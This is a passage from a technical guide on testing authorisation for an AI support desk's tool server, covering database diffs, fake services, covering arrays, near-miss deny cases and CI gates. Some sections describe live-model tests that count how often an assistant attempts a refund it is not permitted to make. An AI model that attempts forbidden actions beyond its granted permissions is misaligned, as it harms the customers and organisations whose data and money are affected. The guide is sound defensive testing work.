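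Suppose the test takes *S*₀ inside its transaction, and the server then wrongly commits Vera's refund over its own connection. Under the stricter isolation settings, the test's queries still return the data as they were when its transaction began, so *S*₁ matches *S*₀ and the test misses the refund. The rollback at the end discards only the test's own changes. The refund stays in the database and is treated as normal starting data in the next test.

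If the server has to share the test's transaction, its commits are not final, so code that waits for a commit before sending an email or queuing a job may never run. The simplest solution is to let the server commit as it would in production, take each snapshot over a new connection, and restore the database afterwards. If the system has replicas (copies of the database that are updated after a delay), the snapshots should come from the original.

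A test can also miss a change if it reads the data through the caller's own account. Vera isn't allowed to read invoices, so if the test requests invoice 318 with her token before and after the refund, it gets the same 403 both times and finds no difference. Sahin and Arcuri's method normally adds reads that use the same login as the call being checked. They had to treat calls that failed with 401, 403 or 404 separately, because the right way to read the object depends on why the call failed.

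A partly restricted account is more misleading because its reads succeed. Suppose Bruno requests a refund on invoice 901, which belongs to another organisation. The server returns a 403 but has already created the refund under that organisation. Bruno's account lists only his own organisation's refunds, so the list looks the same as before. Snapshots should use a separate read-only database account that can read every table and that the tool server never uses.

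Tests that run at the same time and share a database can make the diff unreliable. If Bruno's allow case runs in parallel with Vera's deny case, his refund may appear in her diff, and her case fails even though the server correctly refused her. Someone may then add the refunds table to the permitted list to stop the false failures, which would stop the test from detecting the fault it was written for. Vera's case can also pass when it should fail, because another test may restore the database after the server wrongly pays her refund but before *S*₁ is recorded.

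Agent-Diff avoids this by giving each run its own set of tables, which it deletes after scoring. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark of 420 office tasks, builds a new copy of the whole organisation in memory for every attempt, so nothing one attempt writes can reach the next. A support desk that can't create disposable environments can run its tests that compare state one at a time.

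### Effects outside the database

Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications, analytics and caching out of their copies because the agent can't see them and they don't affect whether it completed its task. But some of these effects matter a great deal in a deny case. If a customer receives an email about a refund that Vera was not allowed to order, they will expect the money even if the database contains no refund.

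| Effect | Why the database comparison misses it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | The queue may be a separate program, and the job may run after *S*₁ | Record every message that enters the queue, and let the workers empty it before *S*₁ |
| Email | It leaves through a mail server | Use a fake mail server that keeps every message and delivers none |
| Payment | The money moves at the payment provider | Use a fake provider that records every request |
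| File | The database may contain only its name, or nothing | List all files with checksums before and after |
| Cache | It keeps temporary copies in memory | Compare its entries, then make another call that would use them |
| Change in another service | That service has its own database | Use a fake service, or take snapshots of a test copy |
| Overnight batch | It runs hours after the call | Trigger the batch in the test, or make a delayed second comparison |

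The recorders need the same control as the snapshot. Bruno's refund should produce one payment request and one email to the customer. If the fake mail server records no email after his call, an empty record after Vera's call isn't evidence that her call sent none.

A fake service should normally answer as the real one would after a success. If the fake payment provider returns an error, a faulty handler may stop there, and the test will miss the email it would have sent next. Sadon and colleagues use a gateway in a few of their tasks that reports success, changes nothing, and keeps the full content of the attempted change. They grade every blocked call as if it had succeeded, so a model that quotes a confidential score in a reply to a customer has disclosed it, even though the customer never gets the reply. The same standard suits a deny case, where a single payment request to the fake provider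 is a failure even though no money has moved.

The recorder's position also affects what a test can show. Sadon and colleagues placed their gateway between the agent and the business systems, so it shows what a model attempted but not whether the systems would have refused. To test the support desk's own checks, the fakes have to sit behind the tool server, where they receive requests only for calls the server has allowed.

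Fakes can be wrong. Li, Choe and colleagues compared their fakes with real requests and responses collected from live accounts, fixing 11 recurring kinds of bug in the fakes and documenting 65 peculiarities of the real services. A fake payment provider that recognises only one address for refunds will miss a handler that uses another, so it should record every request, including those it doesn't recognise. A network rule in the test environment that blocks and logs all other outgoing traffic will reveal services that nobody thought to fake.

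Caches need their own test because they can contain permissions. Suppose Vera calls `change_role` to make herself an administrator. A badly written handler caches her new role before checking whether she may change roles, then refuses the call. The database still lists her as a viewer, so the diff contains only the audit entry. But until the cached entry expires, the server treats her as an administrator. After a denied `change_role`, the test should have Vera call a tool that only administrators may use, such as `read_invoice`, and expect a refusal.

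If the suite controls the background workers, it can run them until the queue is empty and then take *S*₁ immediately, instead of guessing how long to wait. Otherwise, the test needs to wait at least as long as the effects of Bruno's call took to appear. If the email about his refund takes four seconds to reach the fake mail server, a test that waits one second after Vera's call will miss a forbidden email every time.

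Some effects have no such limit. A handler might queue a refund for the midnight payment run by writing a line to a file that nobody has listed. The suite can catch this by leaving a few denied calls in a test system overnight, then taking a third snapshot in the morning and comparing again. This is too slow for every case, but one denied call per write-capable tool is enough to reveal a delayed effect that the team didn't know about.

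### Partial writes before a late check

A handler often does several things in order. For a refund, it loads the invoice, creates a refund record, asks the payment provider to send the money, emails the customer and writes to the log. If the authorisation check comes late, the handler can refuse the call after earlier steps have already taken effect.

Database transactions solve only part of the problem. Suppose the whole handler runs in one transaction and checks the invoice's organisation last. When the check fails, the database discards the refund record, but the payment provider has already sent the money. The database comparison finds no refund, and it may find no audit entry either, if the handler wrote that in the same transaction. The test then fails because the audit entry is missing, and the fake provider shows the real fault, which is that the handler sent the refund.

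Denials that depend on the record or the amount are more likely to come from late checks. A role check can run as soon as the call arrives, but an ownership check can only run after the handler has loaded the invoice, and a monthly limit check can only run after the handler has added up the caller's earlier refunds. If a team can use the full set of recorders for only a few cases, it should choose these later denials.

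Calls that name several objects are another likely source. If a later version of `issue_refund` accepts a list of invoices, Bruno might send 318, which he may refund, and 901, which he may not. A handler that processes the list in order refunds the first and refuses the second. The response is a correct 403, but 40 euros have already been refunded. Sahin and Arcuri base their check on the rule that a request should apply all of its changes or none. Under that rule, *D* should contain only the audit entry. If the support desk wants to allow partial success, the tool has to report it as such and the test has to expect it.

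Some automated testing tools already check that a failed operation leaves nothing behind. *REST-ler* (2018) presented a fuzzer that reads a description of a web interface and works out which requests depend on the results of others. An early prototype found several new bugs in GitLab, a service for storing code. A later version, spelled RESTler, added four security rules, which the survey *Testing RESTful APIs* (2022) credits to Atlidakis and colleagues. Under one of these, the resource-leak rule, an object must not exist after a request to create it has failed. Sahin and Arcuri extended the idea to failed attempts to change existing objects. With nine checks of this general kind, EvoMaster found the planted fault in each of nine small examples and 166 faults in 36 real interfaces.

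In the early 2000s, researchers looked for the same fault inside single programs and called it non-atomic exception handling. They deliberately made a program's methods fail at one point after another, and compared each object before and after the failure. A team can adapt this technique by making the authorisation check in a test copy refuse every call, including Bruno's. Any change his refund call still leaves behind must come from code that runs before the check.

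### Testing the read-only label

This work applies to write-capable tools, so the team has to know which tools those are. The tools' own descriptions are an easy source for this, and some enforcement systems use them.

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows how to block changes with a deny policy in IAM, the company's system for managing permissions. The policy refuses a call unless the attribute `tool.isReadOnly` is true. It treats a tool without this annotation as able to write and refuses the call, which is an example of default deny. But the policy can't detect an incorrect annotation, so if a developer marks a tool that deletes records as read-only, the policy allows the call.

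Sadon and colleagues' gateway also had to separate reads from writes, for ten different products, and it used three rules:

- An MCP tool counts as a read only if it declares itself read-only.
- A web request counts as a read if it uses GET or HEAD, the methods meant for fetching data. The exceptions are a few searches that use POST.
- One tool for Amazon's cloud service accepts complete commands, and there the gateway looks at the name of the operation. Names that begin with a verb such as `describe`, `list` or `get` count as reads.

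These rules are fairly cautious, and they suit simulators that closely follow well-documented products. They would be less safe with the applications in the BACFuzz study. Eight of its 15 published flaws use GET requests, and at least four of those requests delete records, including the one that removed user accounts. In Simple Machines Forum, a request labelled `read` changes an alert in the database, and the flaw let users change other people's alerts this way. Sahin and Arcuri have also found interfaces that create objects in response to a GET.

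The suite should therefore treat a label of this kind as a claim to test. The test needs an identity that passes every check, because a correct refusal would stop the handler before it could write anything. The administrator calls each tool labelled read-only with ordinary arguments, and the test asserts that the call succeeds, that *D* contains only an access log entry, and that the recorders stay empty. The starting state should give the tool something to change. For example, the test needs an unread alert to detect that reading one changes its status.

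Whether a call changes anything depends on its arguments as well as the tool. The Amazon tool that accepts complete commands can read with one command and delete with the next, so no single label describes all its calls. The same is true of a file tool that accepts an undocumented `delete` switch. If any accepted argument can cause a change, the team should treat the whole tool as write-capable.

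The team can also connect the read-only tools in a test copy to a database account that has no permission to write. A tool that tries to change the database then fails with an easily noticed error. This check doesn't detect emails or payments, so the recorders are still necessary.

Some of the writes these tests find will be harmless. If `read_invoice` records who last opened an invoice, the team may decide to permit that change when Bruno calls the tool. The team should not permit it when Vera calls the tool, because she is refused and has not opened the invoice. A new name in that field would mean the handler had loaded the invoice before checking her role.

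## How many identities and repetitions are needed?

A deny case with two snapshots, several fake services and a matching allow call takes much longer to run than a plain request, so the number of cases matters. The identity space is the set of all combinations of identity attribute values that can reach a tool in the running system. Its size is the product of the number of values for each attribute. If the tool is treated as another attribute, the support desk has the 144 combinations counted earlier, and 132 of them are candidate deny cases.

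At five seconds each, a suite can run all 132 in 11 minutes. But every new attribute multiplies the total. If the server also has to distinguish a person from an agent acting for that person, there are 288 combinations, and three ways of logging in would raise that to 864. A company with 40 roles and 60 tools has 14,400 combinations even without those additions, which would take 20 hours to run. *Access Control Policy Tool (ACPT)*, a NIST presentation, gives the more extreme example of 34 on-off switches, which have about 17 billion possible settings.

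### One account per group

A company may have thousands of live accounts, which adds to the problem. The usual answer is to group accounts that have the same effective permissions in the export and test one account from each group. Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon, in *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, similarly generated tests for each role and then picked one of that role's users at random.

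This assumes that the code treats all members of a group alike. The support desk's export shows how that assumption can fail. Its nine identities have only six different sets of tools. The support agent, the night agent and the viewer covering on Friday may all call `search_tickets` and `reply_ticket`, and the refund auditor has the same tools as the reporting agent acting for Bruno. But these permissions come from different sources, and the server works them out with different code. A suite that tested only the support agent would never run the code that ends the Friday viewer's temporary grant.

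Grouping accounts by both their effective permissions and the source of those permissions is therefore safer. The desk would still have all nine kinds, but 4,000 staff accounts might shrink to a few dozen groups. A group can still contain an exception. A developer may have written a condition for one named user during an emergency, or accounts from before a database migration may lack an organisation number. Picking a different member of the group for each run gives the suite some chance of finding such an account. The test should record which account it used so that developers can reproduce any failure.

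### Covering arrays

Grouping reduces the number of values each attribute can take, but the number of combinations is still the product of those numbers. A covering array is a test set in which every combination of values of any *t* attributes occurs in at least one test. The number *t* is the array's strength, and strength two gives pairwise coverage.

The NIST presentation has a small example with two kinds of people, two actions and two resources. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough for pairwise coverage:

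| Person | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | write | grades |
| Faculty | view | records |
| Student | view | grades |
| Student | write | records |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of their values, but no test has a student try to write grades, which is probably the call a school would most want to check. Three-way coverage would include it, but with only three attributes that means running all eight tests.

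The savings are much larger with many attributes. The 34 switches need 11 tests for pairwise coverage, 33 for three-way and 522 for six-way. The presentation justifies stopping at six-way coverage with the empirical rule that, in reports of real failures, no more than six conditions had to interact to cause one.

At the support desk, a pairwise suite has to contain every pairing of the 4 roles with the 6 tools, so it needs at least 24 tests. A three-way suite has to combine each pairing with each of the 3 account states, so it needs at least 72. Suites of exactly these sizes exist. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate suites of this kind, including PICT and NIST's ACTS.

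### How pairwise tests miss a dropped check

Suppose a developer deletes the check that compares the caller's organisation with the record's. The server now wrongly accepts the 12 combinations in which the role may use the tool and the account is active, but the organisation is wrong. A test can reveal the deletion only if it uses one of these 12.

A pairwise suite must include another organisation's record with every role, every tool and every account state. Six tests can do all of that:

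| Role | Tool | Account state | Another reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | `issue_refund` | Active | Role |
| Viewer | `read_invoice` | Suspended | Role and account |
| Support agent | `search_tickets` | Suspended | Account |
| Billing manager | `reply_ticket` | Suspended | Role and account |
| Administrator | `change_role` | Suspended | Account |
| Administrator | `delete_ticket` | Revoked | Account |

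The suite's other 18 tests are on the caller's own organisation. The server refuses all six calls in the table without comparing organisations, and the suite passes.

Three-way coverage catches some missing organisation checks, but not all. It guarantees a test in which an administrator with an active account requests another organisation's record. Since administrators are allowed to call every tool, that test exposes a server that has lost the organisation check everywhere. But developers often write the check separately inside each tool. If only `issue_refund` has lost it, the three-way suite will include a refund call with an active account and another organisation's invoice, but the caller in that test could be a viewer. The server would then refuse the call because of the viewer's role, and the test wouldn't reveal the missing check.

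Testers call this effect input masking. *An Experiment to Compare Combinatorial Testing in the Presence of Invalid Values* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) measured it with simulated programs that run a series of checks, one of them faulty. With six checks, and one valid and one invalid value for each input, pairwise suites found the faulty check in 55% of cases, three-way suites in 72% and five-way suites in 95%. With two valid values per input, pairwise suites always found a faulty first check but found a faulty sixth check only 61% of the time. Organisation checks are usually among the later ones.

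These figures may be too favourable for authorisation. In the simulation, a faulty check returned a wrong answer as soon as it received an invalid value, so only earlier checks could hide the fault. A deleted authorisation check lets the call continue, so any later check can also hide the fault by refusing the call.

### The near-miss set

Fögen and Lichter's remedy is to put exactly one invalid value in each negative test. For authorisation, this gives the near-miss case, which differs from an allowed call in one attribute. The support desk has 12 allowed calls from which to build near-miss cases.

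| Change | Count | Near-miss cases |
|---|---|---|
| Another organisation's record | 12 allowed calls × 1 other organisation | 12 |
| Suspended or revoked account | 12 allowed calls × 2 other states | 24 |
| A role that may not use the tool | Denied cells of the matrix | 12 |
| Total | | 48 |

All 12 denied cells qualify because an administrator could make each of those calls. The other 84 denied combinations each have at least two things wrong. Of the 48 near-miss cases, 28 involve write-capable tools and need the full comparison of stored data.

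If the server checks role, organisation and account state separately, deleting any one check lets through exactly the near-miss cases in one row of the table. The suite therefore catches the deletion, even if it affects only one tool. A suite of the other 84 cases would still pass after any single deletion, despite being almost twice as large.

The near-miss set also grows more slowly than the identity space. If the desk adds a rule that staff must call from the company network, the number of combinations doubles to 288, but the near-miss set gains only 12 cases, one for each allowed call.

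Existing tools can generate part of the set. *Combinatorial Robustness Testing with Negative Test Cases* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) reports that ACTS and PICT let a tester mark values as invalid, and the tools then put one of them in each negative test. This works for a suspended account, which is invalid whichever tool is called. It doesn't work for Vera's refund, because "viewer" and `issue_refund` are each valid and only the combination is forbidden. The tester has to take those 12 cases from the matrix.

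Research on access rules gives some support for choosing tests this way. *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) compares ways of testing rules written in XACML, a standard language for attribute-based access control. It reports very good results from MC/DC, a criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. A near-miss case and its matching allow case show this for one condition.

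Pretschner and colleagues compared test suites on the policies of a library, a hospital, an auction site and a meeting system, counting how many faults deliberately added to the rules each suite detected. Pairwise suites that ignored the rules did no better than random tests of the same size on any policy. Several methods that chose tests from the rules did better. One used about one test per rule, or 17% of all possible tests on average, and beat random selection on three of the four policies. The researchers could not explain why so few tests did so well, and they declined to generalise from four small policies.

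The remaining 84 cases can catch faults that the near-miss cases miss. Suppose the server's lookup crashes only when a suspended account requests another organisation's invoice, and the error handler lets the call through. No near-miss case would trigger that fault. The desk has few enough cases to run all 132, and should do so at least sometimes. A company with 14,400 combinations could run its near-miss set and add a covering array to catch faults that appear only when several unusual values occur together.

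### The NIST pseudo-exhaustive method

NIST researchers have worked out when a covering array of denials is enough. *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing of Attribute Based Access Control Rules* (Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to access control, and *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing of Rule Based Systems* (Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues, 2018) extended it to other rule-based systems. A test set is pseudo-exhaustive if it covers every combination of the values on which a decision depends. Attributes that don't affect the decision do not need to be combined with everything else.

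The method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the rules as a list of grant terms. Each term is a set of conditions that must all hold, and the system grants access if any term is satisfied. Let *k* be the number of conditions in the longest term.
2. Write one grant test for each term, choosing the other attributes so that no other term is satisfied. If the rules grant access for "a and b" or for "c and d", the test for "a and b" must not also satisfy "c and d". Otherwise the second term could grant access and hide a fault in the first.
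3. Generate a covering array of strength *k* that leaves out every combination the rules grant. The system should deny every test in this array.

The tester then doesn't need a separate list of expected results, because every test in one set should succeed and every test in the other should fail.

The method works despite masking, even though a denial test may have several wrong attributes. Suppose the desk's rule for refunds by billing managers loses its organisation condition. The faulty rule lets any billing manager with an active account call `issue_refund`. A denial array of strength three or more must contain a test with those three values. The array excludes permitted calls, so the invoice in that test must belong to another organisation. The server accepts the call, and the test fails. The pairwise suite shown earlier had too low a strength. It also mixed allowed calls with denied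 ones, so an allowed call could supply the pairs that mattered.

At the support desk, every grant term has four conditions, and there are only four attributes. The method therefore produces 12 grant tests and all 132 denials, which saves nothing. It becomes useful when each rule depends on a few attributes out of many. In a poster, Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, in *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, calculate the number of tests for 20 rules, using one covering array of denials per rule. With three-way coverage, the figures are:

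| Attributes | Values per attribute | Grant tests | Tests in one denial array | Denial tests for 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 80 | 36 | 720 |
| 100 | 2 | 80 | 45 | 900 |
| 50 | 4 | 80 | 306 | 6,120 |
| 50 | 6 | 80 | 1,041 | 20,820 |

Denials outnumber grants by 9 to 1 in the first row and by 260 to 1 in the last. Doubling the number of attributes increases the number of denial tests by only a quarter, but going from two values to six multiplies it by 29. A team that wants a smaller suite should therefore try merging values before dropping attributes. The abstract of *Rule Based Systems* describes a single denial array for the whole set of rules. If that is possible, the first row would need roughly 36 denial tests instead of 720.

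The method is complete only under certain conditions:

- **The array is strong enough.** Its strength must be at least the number of conditions in the longest grant term. The abstract gives six as the practical maximum at the time.
- **The faults are simple enough.** If the code wrongly grants access only when more than *k* particular values coincide, the array may never combine them.
- **The lists of attributes and values are complete.** *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) points out that compiling these lists takes deep knowledge of the system. If nobody lists "revoked" as an account state, no array will include it.
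- **Nothing else affects the decision.** A server that reuses an earlier caller's approval can pass every test in one order and fail in another.
- **The system grants or denies, and denies by default.** If an explicit denial can override a grant, the tester must first rewrite it as an extra condition on the grant terms, which makes them longer.

Like any suite generated from the rules, these tests can't reveal a mistake in the rules themselves.

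### Repeating a test that involves a model

A server that checks Vera's role normally gives the same answer every time, so repeating a direct call 300 times adds little. Repetition matters when the test involves a model's random output, for instance when the suite sends "refund invoice 318" through the assistant and fails the run if the model attempts the refund.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels across five runs, though some of the changes came from the labelling. At temperature one, about 13% to 24% did. Larsen recommends one to ten runs per prompt, depending on temperature, to find the label a model usually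 gets, but finding a rare forbidden call takes many more.

Let *p* be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

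| Clean runs | Exact bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A model that failed in 1% of runs would produce 300 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time.

Published evaluations often use few runs. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, uses four runs per combination and warns that four clean runs don't establish deterministic safety. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples per prompt, then rose, and settled only after more samples. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends choosing the number of runs from a target precision and a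 budget rather than by custom. A team that would tolerate a 5% failure rate needs 59 clean runs, and one that would tolerate 1% needs 299. Testing all 48 near-miss cases at the 1% limit would take more than 14,000 model runs, so most teams will want to repeat a few important prompts and test the server's checks directly.

The formula also works at other confidence levels. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To show with 99% confidence that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands, the software had to handle 4,603 demands in a row without a failure.

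If a team responds to a failure by starting again until it gets a clean series, even a bad system will eventually pass. At the support desk, a model that fails in 1% of runs has about a 63% chance of producing at least one clean series of 300 runs in 20 attempts. Unless the system changes, the failed runs have to stay in the count. With one failure, the same 1% bound requires 473 runs in total.

### What counts as an independent run

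Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, show how much the bound depends on what the tester counts. They rechecked program fixes that a benchmark had accepted, to see whether grading without a network connection would reject any. It rejected none of the 59 fixes for which removing the connection could matter. If those fixes are independent, the bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%. But they came from only 25 tasks, and the bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. A further 13 fixes could not be evaluated, and counting them as rejections raises the bound for fixes to 27.17%.

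The same problems arise at the support desk. If a tester repeats each of 30 wordings ten times, the 300 clean runs cover only 30 ways of asking for a refund. Counting each wording as one sample gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of wordings that would fail in such a test. Runs that time out also need a separate count, because the model may have been about to make the call.

The count must also include only trials that exercise the rule being tested. Only one of Stettler and colleagues' 60 refund trials tested the limit, and one run without a failure gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

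### Untested prompts and hand-picked identities

Three hundred clean runs of "refund invoice 318" are evidence only about that wording, with the model, system prompt and tools used in the test. A different wording, such as "Bruno is on holiday and asked me to refund invoice 318", may have a much higher failure probability.

A tester can widen the claim by drawing 300 prompts at random from real conversations and running each once. The bound then applies to the average failure rate over conversations like those. Littlewood and Wright assume this setting, since the reactor's owner had a simulator that produced demands representative of real use. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that likewise rely on random testing and information about the inputs. But an average below 1% is compatible with one wording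 in 200 that works every time, and an attacker who finds that wording will keep using it.

Hand-picked identities have the same limitation. If all 48 near-miss cases pass, the formula gives 6% for *n* = 48, but that figure doesn't apply to the other denied combinations because the 48 were not chosen at random. The case for using them rests on an argument about which checks each one can expose.

Random sampling is a good way to check whether live accounts in a group behave alike. Suppose the desk has copied its 4,000 staff accounts into a test system, draws 300 at random, and has each request another organisation's invoice. If the server refuses all 300, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the accounts, or 40 people, could read it. To rule out even one exception, the tester has to try all 4,000, which takes less than six hours at five seconds each.

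## How should the tests run in continuous integration?

Continuous integration (CI) runs tests automatically whenever code or configuration changes, and can block the change if a test fails. The support desk has 300 generated deny cases, and many need a restored database and several fake services. Some prompts also need dozens of runs with a live model. Running everything after every edit would be slow and expensive, so the desk can divide the tests into three tiers.

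| Tier | What runs | A fault it can find | When | What blocks a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy tests | The access rules alone, without a server | A rule that lets viewers issue refunds | Every commit | One failure |
| Server tests | The real tool server, called under each test identity, with no model or a scripted one | A handler that never consults the rules | Every proposed change, every night and before a release | One failure |
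| Live-model tests | The whole assistant with its usual model | A model that often attempts refunds for viewers | Every week, and when the model, the prompt or a tool description changes | More forbidden attempts than a stated limit |

A single failed policy or server test is enough to stop a release, because it usually identifies a call that anyone in Vera's position could repeat. A forbidden attempt by a live model is less serious if the server refuses it, and even a good model may make one occasionally, so live-model tests can allow refused attempts up to a set limit. If a refund goes through during a live-model test, the server has failed and the release should stop.

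### Policy tests

A policy test sends the rules an invented request and compares their decision with the expected one. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* explains how to do this for an open-source policy engine whose rules are in a language called Rego. The tests can read their cases from a data file, so the desk can reuse the cases it generated from its role export:

```rego
test_denied[id] if {
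    some id, call in data.deny_cases
    not authz.allow with input as call
}
```

In the documentation's example, each test takes about a microsecond. The example also shows why policy tests need allow cases. Deleting one of its two granting rules makes the test for that grant fail, but both deny tests still pass. A misspelt field in a request can also make a deny test pass wrongly, because no rule matches the request and the policy denies it.

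OpenFGA's *Testing Models* describes a stricter test, which lists everyone who should hold a relation to an object and fails if the actual holders differ. If finance staff wrote such a list for `issue_refund`, the test would catch the mistaken grant to the auditors.

### Server tests

Some convenient ways of testing a server bypass its access control. In Model Context Protocol's *Testing*, a guide to the protocol's Python software kit, the test client connects directly to the server object, without a network port. This works well for functional tests, but it sends no HTTP request that could carry Vera's token. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, skips its authorisation checks when a server communicates through standard input and output. Every deny case that relies on those checks would then fail, even if the rules were correct.

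FastMCP recommends testing authentication with a helper called `asgi_client`, which passes requests to the server's real HTTP application inside the test process. Authentication runs as it does in production, and a second helper, `HeadlessOAuth`, completes the login without a browser.

The test tokens also have to resemble the real ones. FastMCP can read a caller's role from the token, but identity providers store roles under different field names. If the test tokens use the wrong name, FastMCP finds no role and refuses everyone. The deny cases still pass, so only the allow cases reveal the mistake.

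The form of a refusal depends on where the developers put the rule. If they attach it to a single tool, FastMCP returns a "not found" error to unauthorised callers. A server-wide rule produces an explicit authorisation error in a response with HTTP status 200. A deny case that accepts "not found" as a refusal will therefore keep passing after somebody renames the tool.

FastMCP's testing guide recommends a fresh setup for each test, which stops tests from affecting one another. Tests for reused approvals, the fault that Huang and colleagues found, are the exception because they need a server that keeps running.

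### Scripted models

Testing checks inside the assistant application requires a stand-in for the model. Pydantic's *Testing*, a guide to the agent toolkit Pydantic AI, describes two. `TestModel` calls every tool with made-up values, such as the letter "a" for a location. Such values are no use for a deny case, because a refund on invoice "a" would fail whoever requested it. `FunctionModel` runs a function that the tester writes, so it can request a refund of exactly 40 euros on invoice 318. The guide also recommends a setting that blocks accidental calls to live models. Without it, a test could count a live model's refusal as a denial by the system.

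LangChain's *Unit testing* describes a stand-in for the model that returns prepared responses in order, such as a tool call followed by a final answer. If several tests share one stand-in, the responses run out and later tests fail before they call any tool. A deny case that treats every error as a refusal would count that error as a pass.

Tests with scripted models also can't detect changes at the model provider. Tigera, a security vendor, warns in *How to Stub LLMs for AI Agent Security Testing and Governance* that scripted tests will still pass if a provider changes the format of its tool calls, even though the real application breaks. It recommends a few nightly runs against the live service.

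### A failure threshold for the live model

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a release gate with three outcomes: deploy, block, or manual review when the evidence is inconclusive. The support desk could apply this to Vera's refund request by sending it through the assistant 59 times. If the model never attempts the refund, the release goes ahead. One or two attempts mean that a person decides, and three or more block the release. How often each outcome occurs depends on the model's true rate of forbidden attempts:

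| True rate of attempts | Release | A person decides | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| 10% | Under 1% | 6% | 94% |

Under the zero-failure bound, 59 clean runs correspond to a 5% limit. The team has to choose its limits before it sees the results.

Bhardwaj's gate instead compares a new version with the previous one and looks for a drop in the pass rate, so it would accept a model that attempts forbidden refunds as often as its predecessor did. For CI, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. That is too coarse for refunds, since a model that went from making no forbidden attempts to making them in 10% of runs could pass.

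Bhardwaj calculates that 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per run. But the experiments in the same paper cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At that price, the desk could run ten prompts 59 times each for about $18.

It is hard to save money by testing only the prompts that a change affects because, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, a change to an LLM agent does not directly show which prompts those are. The study instead estimates the full score from past results and part of a new run, but it did not test whether such estimates are good enough for release decisions. The desk should also use the same prompts when it compares releases. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the success rate fell as the questions became harder, so a lower score did not necessarily mean a worse release.

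### A pipeline for the support desk

Most teams submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the main code. The desk's pipeline could look like this:

```yaml
every_commit:
  - policy_tests: all cases
every_pull_request:
  - create: server, database, fake mail and payment services
  - completeness_check
  - server_tests: 102 near-miss cases
  - destroy: always, whatever the result
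every_night:
  - copy: production roles into staging
  - completeness_check
  - server_tests: all 300 deny cases
  - live_model: 10 prompts, once each
every_week:
  - live_model: 10 prompts, 59 times each
before_release:
  - server_tests: all 300 deny cases
  - live_model: 59 times each, if the model, prompt or tools changed
```

The near-miss cases come from the nine identities in the export. Their 24 allowed pairs give 24 cases with another organisation's record and 48 with a suspended or revoked account. The 30 denied pairs bring the total to 102. At five seconds per case, the near-miss cases take under nine minutes, and all 300 deny cases take 25 minutes.

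One parameterised test, which runs once for each case in a file, covers all the server tests:

```
for case in load_cases("deny/"):
    test(name=case.id, retries=0):
        result = judge(case)
        save_result(case.id, result, server_version, case.export)
        assert result == "pass"
```

Here `judge` is the function shown earlier with the state diff added, and it includes the matching allow case. An inconclusive result also blocks the release, because the team doesn't yet know whether the server refuses the call.

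Plain, a Python web framework, uses a similar sequence to test its MCP server against the protocol's specification. A script starts the server, waits for it to respond, runs a pinned version of the tests, and shuts the server down whether or not they pass. It then returns the tests' exit code so that the CI system can detect a failure.

### The completeness check

A suite can pass every test and still omit a new tool or role. At each build, the completeness check compares the expected results with the live tool list and the current role export:

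```
tools = all_pages("tools/list", admin_token, cache=off)
identities = current_role_export()
assert pairs(identities, tools) == pairs_in(expected_results)
```

Suppose a developer adds a tool called `export_customers`. The desk now has 63 pairs of identity and tool, and nine of them have no expected result. The build fails until somebody enters "allow" or "deny" for each. A person has to decide who is entitled to call the tool, and the refusals need a matching allow case, so the build doesn't fill the gaps with "deny" automatically, even though that would be quicker.

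The comparison also catches deny cases left over from removed tools. These cases may keep passing because the server reports that the tool doesn't exist, but the comparison fails because the suite still contains pairs that the live system does not.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may split its tool list into pages, so the check has to request every page to get the full list. According to the protocol's Python documentation, a shared gateway may also return another user's cached list if the server has marked the list as public.

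Even an ordinary client may omit a tool from its list. The protocol lets a tool definition specify that clients copy an argument into an HTTP header. If that instruction is invalid, clients that connect over HTTP must omit the tool, but the server may still run it for anyone who calls it by name. The completeness check should therefore read the server's raw response. It can also store a checksum of each tool's description and arguments, so that a change to either triggers a review.

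### Triggers beyond code changes

Permissions and model behaviour can change without a commit to the desk's code.

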